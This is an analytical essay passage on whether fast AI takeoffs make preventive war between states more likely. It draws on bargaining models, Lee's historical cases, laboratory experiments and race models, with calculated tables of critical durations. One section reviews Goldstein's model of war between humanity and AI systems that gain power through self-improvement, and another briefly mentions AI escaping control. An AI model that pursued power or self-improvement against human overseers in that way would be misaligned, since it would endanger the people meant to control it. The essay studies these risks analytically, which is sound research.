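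*When Do Power Shifts Lead to War?* (Kim and Morrow 1992) disputes the mechanism itself. It argues that if both states can foresee a shift, the rising state will ask for a little more as it grows and the declining state will grant it, so grievances never build up enough to cause a major war. In the paper's model, wars occur because the two sides evaluate the changing risks differently. A change in the expected outcome of a war does not by itself give either state a motive to fight.

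For slow shifts, this is close to what Powell and Krainin predict. But Kim and Morrow assume that concessions can keep pace with the shift. Past shifts were usually slow enough for that, so the historical record can't settle which account is right about much faster shifts.

The two sides agree about the cost of war. Kim and Morrow also find war more likely when the expected costs are lower. They stress "expected" because, they say, no state starts a war that it thinks will be long and bloody. The Thirty Years' War began with a revolt in Bohemia, the First World War with an Austrian attack on Serbia, and the Second with a war between Germany and Poland, and each grew when other powers joined. The formulas should therefore use the d that leaders expect at the start, which may be a small fraction of what the war eventually destroys. Kim and Morrow's statistical results also show that estimates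 of a state's strength have to include its allies' support. A declining state can sometimes delay its decline by finding new allies.

### Lee's twelve shifts between great powers

In *When Are Power Shifts Dangerous*, Lee (2006) asks why some power shifts lead to war and others don't. Lee studies twelve pairs of great powers between 1860 and 1945 whose relative GDP changed by at least 20 percent over roughly a decade, and attributes the difference to the declining state's military strategy. An attrition strategy wears down the enemy's main force through frontal attacks. A manoeuvre strategy gets around or through the front line, cuts the enemy's communications and traps its army, as Germany did to France in 1940.

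| Declining state's strategy | Pairs | Declining state started a war | Rising state started a war | No war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manoeuvre | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Attrition | 7 | 1 | 4 | 2 |

Every declining state with a manoeuvre strategy attacked. An attrition strategy did not guarantee peace, but only one of the seven states that had one, Austria-Hungary in 1914, started the war. Lee counts a theory as successful in a case if it correctly predicts both whether war occurred and who began it. By that standard, strategy accounts for seven of the twelve cases. A theory based on the declining state's military superiority accounts for four, a theory based on whether technology and geography favour attackers accounts for three, and power transition theory accounts for two. Lee estimates that random guessing would get about three right.

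Lee gives three reasons for the pattern, and all of them fit the bargaining models. With a manoeuvre strategy, the declining state expects to win quickly and with few losses, which means a low d. The strategy also depends on surprise, so the declining state can't prove how strong it is without ruining the plan, and the rising state offers too little. This is Fearon's problem of private information. Finally, the strategy works only while the rising state's defences have gaps. Once the rising state has enough troops to fill them, the declining state must resort to attrition, and its chance of winning drops by much more than its share of GDP does.

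The third reason helps explain how such slow economic changes could lead to preventive war. If the odds of winning followed the ratio of the two economies, a 20 percent change, the minimum for inclusion in the sample, would raise an even chance of winning only to 0.55. Spread over ten years with δ at 0.96, that shift couldn't make war unavoidable even if fighting had no costs, because each year's stake would exceed that year's loss. For the models to account for wars like these, a modest economic change must sometimes produce a large change in p. An analyst who estimated Δ from GDP or computing power could miss the large change.

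Lee doesn't measure speed, so the comparison can't show that strategy matters more than speed. The dates of the cases don't solve this problem, because most of the ten periods that ended in war stop in the year it broke out, which makes them shorter. Those ten periods lasted 19 years on average, and the two peaceful ones lasted 37.

Lee's sample also includes only pairs in which the declining state's planners saw the rising state as their main enemy in a region. This is one reason why ten of the twelve pairs ended in war, so that proportion can't be used to estimate how often power shifts lead to war in general. Eight of the ten wars were part of the two world wars, so they are far from independent. Germany appears in 1914 both as a declining state that attacked Russia and as a rising state that attacked France and Britain. A two-state model has to treat these as separate decisions, though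 Germany's leaders made them together.

A government that has decided to attack will look for a promising plan, so its strategy may be a result of the decision rather than its cause. Lee answers that Austria-Hungary wanted war and still had only an attrition strategy. This is only one case, but it shows that a state can't always find a better plan when it needs one.

Four of the five states with a manoeuvre strategy eventually lost: France in 1871, Germany in 1918 and 1945, and Japan in 1945. Their leaders overestimated their chances, underestimated the cost, or accepted terrible odds because the alternative seemed worse. So even where an outside expert would put d too high for war to make sense, a government with an ingenious plan may disagree.

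Lee leaves out the years after 1945 because nuclear weapons might change the calculation, which limits what we can infer from the cases about the United States and China. Lee thinks the argument still holds against states without a reliable nuclear deterrent, and suggests that it explains why Washington fought Iraq but has not attacked North Korea, where it expected a long war of attrition. For AI, the equivalent of a manoeuvre strategy would be a plan to disable a rival's programme quickly, for example through a cyberattack on a few critical data centres, before the rival improves its security.

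### Commitment problems in the laboratory

An experimenter can change one thing and hold the rest fixed, while historical cases differ in many ways at once. Tingley varied players' patience in an experiment based on Fearon's model. Pairs of anonymous players bargain over a stake worth 1 in each round. A lottery replaces war and costs each player 0.2. The rising player's chance of winning the lottery is 0.3 in the first round and 0.7 in every later round.

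After each round, the game continued with a fixed probability, which acted as the discount factor. This probability was 0.3 in some sessions and 0.7 in others. Fearon's condition predicts that the players will reach a deal in the short game (0.3), with the rising player offering 0.73 of the first stake. In the long game (0.7), it predicts that the declining player will reject any offer, even the entire stake.

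Each version had 36 students, who were paid according to their results. Each student played every other student in the session, and then the whole procedure was repeated. The table shows how often the declining player rejected the first offer, which is the game's version of preventive war.

| Offers counted | Rejected in the short game (0.3) | Rejected in the long game (0.7) |
|---|---|---|
| All, first repetition | 55% | 54% |
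| All, second repetition | 51% | 63% |
| 0.7 or more, first repetition | 24% | 43% |
| 0.7 or more, second repetition | 35% | 61% |

Players in both versions rejected nearly all offers below half, so the clearest comparison is between generous offers. Players rejected offers of at least 0.7 much more often when the expected future was longer, as the model predicts. Tingley notes that Michael McBride and Stergios Skaperdas, working independently with a different model, also found that a longer future led to more conflict.

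The model does much worse at predicting the amount of conflict. Players rejected half of all offers in the short game, where it predicts no rejections, and accepted more than a third in the long game, where it predicts that every offer will be rejected. Some of the conflict in the short game arose because the rising players offered too little, 0.56 on average in the first repetition and 0.63 in the second. The experiment therefore supports the direction in which patience moves the risk, but it doesn't support treating a critical duration of 5.8 years as a sharp line, with war at five years and peace at six.

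Besides patience, the treatment also changes the relative cost of war. The lottery costs the two players a combined 0.4, which is 28 percent of the expected total in the short game but only 12 percent in the long one. If Tingley had raised the cost in the long game to 28 percent, the model would still have predicted war, but behaviour in the two games might have differed less.

Players behaved more as the theory predicts once they had experience with the game. Across all offers, the length of the game made no real difference in the first repetition and a 12-point difference in the second, which was only weakly significant. Political leaders would have no chance to practise a takeoff, but Tingley suggests that they might still behave more like the model than students do, because they have dealt with shifting power before.

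Another experiment varied the size of the shift. In *Preventive wars*, Abbink, Dong and Huang (2023) had a rising player make an offer in each of two stages, with the odds moving in that player's favour between them. A smaller shift led to fewer preventive wars, and so did letting the rising player make a binding commitment. The effect of binding commitments is good evidence that the commitment problem was causing the fighting. High costs almost eliminated war, but only when the first offer was large enough. This matches the difference between Powell's threshold and Fearon's.

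Abbink and colleagues also found that repeated interaction made preventive war less likely. This seems to contradict Tingley's result, but the two are compatible if repetition means different things in the two experiments. In Tingley's long game, more rounds leave a player exposed to a stronger opponent for longer, and players never knowingly meet the same opponent in a new game. When the same two people start a new game together, the rising player has a reputation to protect and can benefit from being generous. States that compete over many issues for decades face elements of both situations. If a takeoff gave one of them a permanent and decisive advantage, there would be no new game, and Tingley's experiment would be the better guide.

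Neither experiment varies the speed of the power shift, though this would be easy to do. With Tingley's settings for the long game, Fearon's model predicts war if the rise from 0.3 to 0.7 takes one step or two equal steps, and peace if it takes three or more. Comparing one step with four would test whether faster shifts make war more likely, the claim on which the comparison of fast and slow takeoffs depends.

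Dong and Huang (2026), in *Economic Integration, Sanctions, and Preventive War*, have registered an experiment that is closer to the situation with AI. In their game, economic integration gives the players more to divide but also shifts power faster towards the rising player, and the declining player can sometimes use sanctions to reduce the shift. They expect war at medium integration, because the shift is already large and sanctions are still weak. They expect peace at high integration, because the threat of severe sanctions restrains the rising player. If the results support these predictions, cutting economic ties with a rising AI power could remove one way to restrain it without force.

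### Ukraine and Iran

Posen (2025), in *Putin's Preventive War*, argues that Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine fits the logic of preventive war. In his account, growing military cooperation between Ukraine and NATO probably convinced Vladimir Putin that he had little time left to stop Ukraine from joining the alliance and shifting the balance of power against Russia.

In the models' terms, the cooperation was a gradual shift and membership would have been a jump, since an attack on Ukraine would then have risked war with the whole alliance. This resembles the earlier example of ten slow years followed by a jump. The case is therefore better evidence for the importance of a large jump that seems close than for the importance of how fast the cooperation was growing. The important factor was how close Putin thought membership was, even if he was wrong.

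Russia's invasion of Ukraine is one case, and scholars discuss it as preventive war because a war took place. Russia could also have invaded because it wanted to control Ukraine for its own sake, and outsiders can't easily separate that motive from prevention. Finland's entry into NATO in 2023 also shifted the balance against Russia, and Russia didn't attack Finland, though most of its army was busy in Ukraine. Many observers believe Moscow expected a quick victory, but Russia was still bombing Ukrainian cities three years after the invasion. If those observers are right, Moscow made the same mistake as most of the attackers Lee studied.

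The strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, by Israel and then the United States, are closer to the limited attacks a state might consider against a rival's AI programme. Years earlier, when many people in Washington's policy circles were calling for an American war to keep Iran from getting nuclear weapons, Kocher's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* used such a war as an example of preventive war.

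A first nuclear weapon would have greatly increased Iran's ability to resist its enemies, so the case supports the claim that the size of a shift matters. But the possible shift was just as large when Kocher was writing, and the United States did not attack then. The timing must have depended on something else, such as how near Iran seemed to a weapon or how much its enemies expected to lose by attacking. Both differ from the speed of the shift. The strikes are also weak evidence about patience, because a government can attack to protect its long-term position or because its leader wants a success before the next election.

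Iran also had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. The strikes show that states will use force against a technology programme on another state's territory, but a government considering strikes on American or Chinese data centres would face far greater damage if the conflict escalated.

Power shifts that lead to attacks attract more attention than those that pass quietly, and China's economic rise is the most important quiet shift so far. Kocher considered a war between the United States and China over this shift a less pressing danger than a war with Iran, but a more serious one. Lee predicted in 2006 that the United States would probably become aggressive as it anticipated its own decline, while China would try to avoid a confrontation. The two countries have since competed over trade and technology without going to war. Under the models, this could be because the shift was slow enough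 to leave time for adjustment, or because nuclear weapons made war too costly at any pace. If the slow pace prevented war, a fast AI takeoff would lack that safeguard.

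## Comparing fast and slow takeoffs in numbers

Suppose two rival states are evenly matched when an AI takeoff begins, and by its end one of them is more likely to win a war. We can compare takeoffs lasting two months, two years and twelve years. For simplicity, assume at first that every military gain follows the software after the same delay, so the shift in power takes exactly as long as the takeoff. Assume also that p, the rising state's probability of winning, increases in a straight line.

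The table gives the critical duration for three final values of p and four costs of war, with δ at 0.96. After each figure, it lists the takeoffs short enough to make war unavoidable in the model.

| Share of the stake that war destroys (d) | p ends at 0.6 | p ends at 0.8 | p ends at 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2.0 years (two months, two years) | 9.1 years (two months, two years) | 13.3 years (all three) |
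| 0.2 | None | 1.6 years (two months) | 5.8 years (two months, two years) |
| 0.3 | None | None | 0.6 years (two months) |
| 0.4 | None | None | None |

In six of the twelve cases, no takeoff is fast enough to make war unavoidable. In one case, with the lowest cost of war and the largest shift in power, even the twelve-year takeoff makes war unavoidable. Speed determines whether war can be avoided only in the other five cases, and the difference between a two-month and a two-year takeoff matters in only two of those.

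A nuclear war would probably destroy far more than 40 percent of what is at stake, so it belongs below the bottom row, where takeoff speed makes no difference. Fearon's chapter in the collection by Kreps and colleagues describes such a world, with a small shift in power and a very destructive war. He writes that his argument does not depend critically on how soon human-level AI or superintelligence arrives. On his estimates, the length of the takeoff would not matter much either. He does find it plausible that an early arrival would be more destabilizing, because governments might panic.

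### Two months against two years

Solving the same condition for d gives the most destructive war that each takeoff could make unavoidable.

| Takeoff | p ends at 0.6 | p ends at 0.8 | p ends at 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two months | 9% | 23% | 31% |
| Two years | 5% | 19% | 27% |
| Twelve years | None | Less than 1% | 8% |

If p ends at 0.8, the two shorter takeoffs give different results only when a war would destroy between 19 and 23 percent of the stake, and nobody can estimate the destruction from a future war that precisely. The two-year and twelve-year takeoffs give different results over a much wider range, from less than 1 percent to 19 percent, so an analyst has some hope of telling whether a war falls inside it. The lower figure comes from partway through the twelve-year shift. The p of 0.6 reached after four years is worth 0.51 today, just above the starting 0.5, but the final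 0.8 is worth only 0.49, too little to force even a war that destroys nothing. With the middle values chosen earlier for a war between nuclear powers, a rise to 0.8 over six years, war is unavoidable only if it would destroy about 11 percent of the stake or less.

The two short takeoffs give similar results because duration affects the condition only through discounting. At a δ of 0.96, the rising state's final strength counts about 8 percent more today if it arrives in two months than if it arrives in two years. Changing the starting odds makes little difference to this comparison. When p ends at 0.95 and d is 0.2, the critical duration is 9.3 years if p starts at 0.4 and 2.7 years if it starts at 0.6, so both short takeoffs make war unavoidable either way.

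The comparison probably understates the effect of speed, because every takeoff in it ends at the same p, whereas faster progress widens a leader's advantage. In the earlier example of a six-month lead, with AI moderately important to the outcome of a war (m = 0.5), p ended at 0.61 at the recent pace of progress and 0.86 on an accelerating path. With d at 0.2, a rise to 0.61 can't make war unavoidable at any speed, but a rise to 0.86 does if it takes less than about 3.4 years. In this example, the faster takeoff is more dangerous mainly because it produces a larger shift in power.

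### Payments, warning and delay

Much of the remaining effect of speed comes from factors the formula leaves out. The next table uses the case where p ends at 0.95 and d is 0.2, in which both short takeoffs make war unavoidable. As before, the stake is worth 100 a year, and the declining state can expect 1,000 from fighting immediately. The chance of recognition is based on the earlier assumptions about intelligence reviews and the six months needed to act.

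| | Two months | Two years | Twelve years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best credible offer to the declining state | 613 | 749 | About 1,340 |
| Loan needed to prevent war | 387 | 251 | None |
| Chance that the rival recognises the takeoff in time | 0% | 82% | Nearly 100% |
| Duration of the shift if the last weapons arrive five years after the takeoff ends | 4.9 years | 6.8 years | 16.8 years |

A deal over the two-month takeoff requires a loan of nearly four years' worth of the stake, compared with two and a half years' worth for the two-year takeoff. The two cases differ more in how much time there is to arrange the loan. Governments have sometimes negotiated large transfers within two years, but two months would hardly be enough time to agree on what to transfer.

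The two-month takeoff gives the rival no chance to respond once it begins, so, like the six-month takeoff described earlier, it can cause a preventive war only if the rival expects it. The two-year takeoff gives the rival a good chance of noticing and attacking, but less than the 88 percent chance that would deter the rising state from trying in the earlier example. Over twelve years, the rival is almost certain to notice, and a deal is also possible. Under these assumptions, a takeoff of "months to years", which Delaney expects to give China time to respond, could give it anything from no chance of responding to a very good one.

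In the last row, military gains no longer all follow the software after the same delay. The first arrive three months after the takeoff begins, and the last arrive five years after it ends. The shift from the two-month takeoff then takes 4.9 years, which is under the critical duration of 5.8, while the shift from the two-year takeoff takes 6.8 years, which makes peace possible. So with uneven delays, whether war is avoidable can depend on the speed of the takeoff in cases where it did not before. Uneven delays can also remove the effect of speed. If p ends at 0.8 and d is 0.2, the critical duration is 1.6 years, and both shifts take longer than that, so neither makes war unavoidable. The rival would also have years to notice the new weapons, even if it had missed the takeoff.

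A government is unlikely to know in advance how long a takeoff will last. Suppose the declining state in the table thinks the takeoff will last either two months or twelve years, and has to decide whether to attack before it finds out which. If it expects the best credible offer in either case, it attacks when it thinks the two-month takeoff is at least 46 percent likely.

If the fast takeoff took two years instead of two months, the declining state could wait six months, see how quickly power was shifting, and still fight with a 39 percent chance of winning. It would therefore attack at once only if it thought the fast takeoff was at least 64 percent likely. When progress is slower, the state loses less by waiting for better information, and the critical duration does not account for this benefit.

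How much time people think they have may also change how they decide. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes a RAND exercise on how the US government should respond to the development of human-level AI. The participants' advice depended on how much time they thought was available, which depended on how they defined the technology. Those who expected the first to develop it to gain an advantage favoured a more aggressive response, which would have required bypassing the government's traditional processes. If real governments behave this way, a takeoff that seems fast could lead to an attack that officials would have rejected after a slower review.

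### Impatient states

Takeoff speed matters more to impatient states. The next table recalculates two of the cases in which both short takeoffs make war unavoidable at a δ of 0.96.

| δ | d = 0.05, p ends at 0.8 | d = 0.2, p ends at 0.95 | Takeoffs that make war unavoidable in both cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 37 years | 24 years | All three |
| 0.96 | 9.1 years | 5.8 years | Two months, two years |
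| 0.80 | 1.7 years | 1.1 years | Two months |

A δ of 0.8 could describe a leader who discounts the future by 4 percent a year, has a one-in-six chance of losing power each year, and doesn't care what happens after losing it. To this leader, strength that a rival gains in two months counts about 50 percent more than strength it gains in two years, compared with 8 percent more at a δ of 0.96. Lengthening the takeoff from two months to two years then makes peace possible in both cases.

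Impatience shortens every critical duration, so fewer takeoffs are fast enough to make war unavoidable. When states are very patient, with a δ of 0.99, even the twelve-year takeoff is fast enough in both cases. Slowing AI development by a year or two would therefore do most to prevent war between governments that care little about the distant future. It would do little to reassure a government that plans for decades, unless it also made the shift smaller or gave time for a deal.

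### When the condition does not hold

"None" in the first table means that a peaceful arrangement is possible, but the two states may still fail to reach it. The critical durations apply if the declining state gets the best deal its rival could credibly offer. If the rising state makes all the offers instead, war begins in any year in which p is about to rise by more than a certain limit. For evenly matched states with a δ of 0.96, that limit ranges from 2.3 percentage points a year when d is 0.05 to 4.9 points when d is 0.4.

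The two-month and two-year takeoffs exceed that limit in all twelve cases. Even the smallest shift, from 0.5 to 0.6, adds 5 points a year when it takes two years. The twelve-year takeoff exceeds the limit in only three cases: when p ends at 0.95 and d is 0.05 or 0.2, and when p ends at 0.8 and d is 0.05.

| Takeoff | Cases of war if the declining state gets the best credible offer | Cases of war if the rising state makes all the offers |
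|---|---|---|
| Two months | 6 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Two years | 4 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Twelve years | 1 of 12 | 3 of 12 |

The difference in speed that matters most depends on the version. When the rising state makes all the offers, two months and two years are equally dangerous, but slowing the takeoff to twelve years removes most of the danger. Real bargaining probably falls between the two versions, so a takeoff of a few years can be dangerous even where the first table shows "None".

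The cases of unavoidable war also depend on the assumptions that the shift will happen whatever the rival threatens, that the two states agree on p, and that the rising state cannot borrow or give up part of its new power. If a government could still cancel a two-year takeoff, and its rival could see the project and credibly threaten to stop it, any of the twelve cases might end in peace.

### Speed in other models of AI conflict

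Several researchers have applied similar reasoning to AI, but they mean different things by speed. Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, uses the bargaining model to study a conflict between humans and AI systems with opposing goals and roughly human-level power. Humanity is the declining side. Goldstein expects AI to gain power through larger training runs, sudden new abilities, and self-improvement. He treats the speed of the power shift as a danger in addition to its size, partly because a fast shift leaves the declining side less time to find allies or reach a compromise.

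The calculations support that argument about time but give less support to his claim about sudden jumps. Goldstein cites Fearon's 1996 model for the view that rational agents may be able to bargain their way through continuous shifts. In that model, power changes only because one side concedes territory, so the two sides control each step. They would not have that control over AI progress that continues whatever they agree to. Every shift in the first table is continuous, and many still make war unavoidable.

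Fearon's model fits another of Goldstein's examples better. Humans and AI systems might bargain over whether the AI may improve itself, and Goldstein sees no obvious compromise, because allowing limited self-improvement also allows a limited shift in power. But in Fearon's model, small shifts that both sides control keep the peace. The difficulty would be ensuring that a small permitted improvement didn't lead to a large one.

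Goldstein also worries that humans and AI would lack shared conventions for limiting a war. Human enemies can agree to spare each other's cities, but AI systems may not have cities. In his illustrative game, each side gets 0.4 if both keep the war limited and 0.1 if both fight a total war. If we read these payoffs as shares of a stake worth 1, a limited war destroys 20 percent of the stake (d = 0.2) and a total war destroys 80 percent (d = 0.8). Missing conventions would then make a war much worse but also make starting one less attractive. A large shift in power can make war unavoidable when d is 0.2, but no shift can when d is 0.8.

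His proposal to cap improvements in AI capabilities holds up well. With d at 0.2, a cap that held the final p to 0.6 instead of 0.95 would make peace possible at any speed. If p still rose to 0.95, spreading the rise over two years instead of two months would not. The cap would work only if neither side could quietly abandon it.

### Models of the race itself

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, ask whether two countries would race. Each chooses between a baseline pace and an accelerated one. Accelerating raises a country's chance of being first, but if either country accelerates, both bear an added risk of catastrophe. Write A for the value of being first, B for the value of being second, x for a cautious country's chance of beating an accelerating rival, and c for the shared cost. A country that accelerates while its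 rival stays cautious gains

(0.5 − x)(A − B) − c

If this is positive, both countries accelerate, although both would be better off if neither did. If it is negative, the outcome is stable whether both countries stay cautious or both accelerate, so caution requires each to trust the other.

Suppose A is 100, B is 20, x is 0.3 and c is 10. The gain from accelerating is 16 − 10 = 6, so both countries race. Abraham and colleagues then let the game continue for many rounds, with a fixed chance h that human-level AI arrives in each. Until it arrives, the countries earn income from ordinary AI. If a country commits to one pace throughout, and caution earns it 1 more per round than accelerating alone would, mutual caution is stable when

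6h/(1 − h) < 1

This requires h to be below one in seven. If a round is a year, the average wait for human-level AI must exceed seven years. The assumption that caution earns more in the meantime is doubtful, since a company that moves faster often has better products to sell. Without that assumption, a country can still have reason to stay cautious if its rival would respond to any acceleration by racing permanently, the wait is long enough, and mutual caution earns more than mutual racing.

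Abraham and colleagues find that a slower arrival makes cooperation easier, which holds under their model's assumptions. But their result concerns the wait before human-level AI arrives, while the critical duration concerns how long power takes to shift. In their model, the whole advantage arrives at once. The countries also can't choose to fight, because the risk of war between great powers is one of the dangers included in c. If the country about to come second could still fight at even odds, and a war would destroy a fifth of the combined 120, it could expect 48 from fighting and only 20 from accepting second place. It would attack unless its rival could compensate it.

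*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) includes hostile action directly. In the simplest version, the United States and China would have the highest economic growth if they cooperated, but in equilibrium they sabotage each other. Root then adds repeated play, the possibility of preemptive strikes, and "wonder weapons" produced by AI breakthroughs, and finds that each makes the rivalry less stable. Cooperation becomes possible when the model also includes dangers that both countries share, such as misuse or AI that escapes control.

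A wonder weapon corresponds to a large Δ, and the option of a preemptive strike can add a first-strike advantage to it. Both can make war unavoidable without changing the length of the takeoff. Root's conclusion therefore fits the right-hand column of the first table better than the left, and it depends on the losses from sabotage or war being small enough to make either worthwhile.

Repeated play makes matters worse in Root's model but can sustain cooperation in the model of Abraham and colleagues. The effect depends on what the countries expect from later rounds. They have reason to be cautious if racing would cost them both future income, but if one of them might gain a decisive weapon in a later round, the other has reason to weaken it beforehand.

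Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) describes a board game about an AI race in which teams play governments, such as those of the United States and China, and other actors. Teams that believe their government is falling behind sometimes use military action to stop the leader from deploying transformative AI, and the game's developers say this concern has grown over time. The players recognise the preventive motive, but they lose nothing real in a war, so d is close to zero for them and almost any large shift in power can make fighting worthwhile. How often they attack is therefore weak evidence of how often governments would.

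### Common errors

The most common mistake is to use the wrong period length. Suppose p rises from 0.5 to 0.8, with d at 0.05 and δ at 0.96. The one-step threshold is a jump of about 0.08. An analyst who treats a ten-year shift as one step sees a jump of 0.3 and wrongly predicts certain war. Peace is possible because the shift takes longer than the critical duration of 9.1 years. Testing each year separately causes the opposite error. A six-year shift adds only 0.05 a year, which is below the threshold, but war is unavoidable because the whole shift takes less than 9.1 years.

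A late takeoff can still be fast. A two-month takeoff expected in twelve years gives governments more time to prepare, but once it is close, the incentive to attack is as strong as for any other two-month takeoff.

Another error is to combine the odds of winning one kind of war with the losses from another. An analyst might take a p of 0.95 from a scenario in which AI wins an all-out war and a d of 0.05 from a scenario of covert sabotage. In the first table, that combination makes war unavoidable for all three takeoffs. But sabotage with such small losses doesn't win the whole stake, and an all-out war that could win it would usually bring far greater losses. Limited attacks need the separate calculation given earlier.

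The boundaries are less exact than they look. In the first case in the table, where p ends at 0.6 and d is 0.05, the two-year takeoff is only about five days shorter than the critical duration. Raising d from 0.05 to 0.051 reverses the result.
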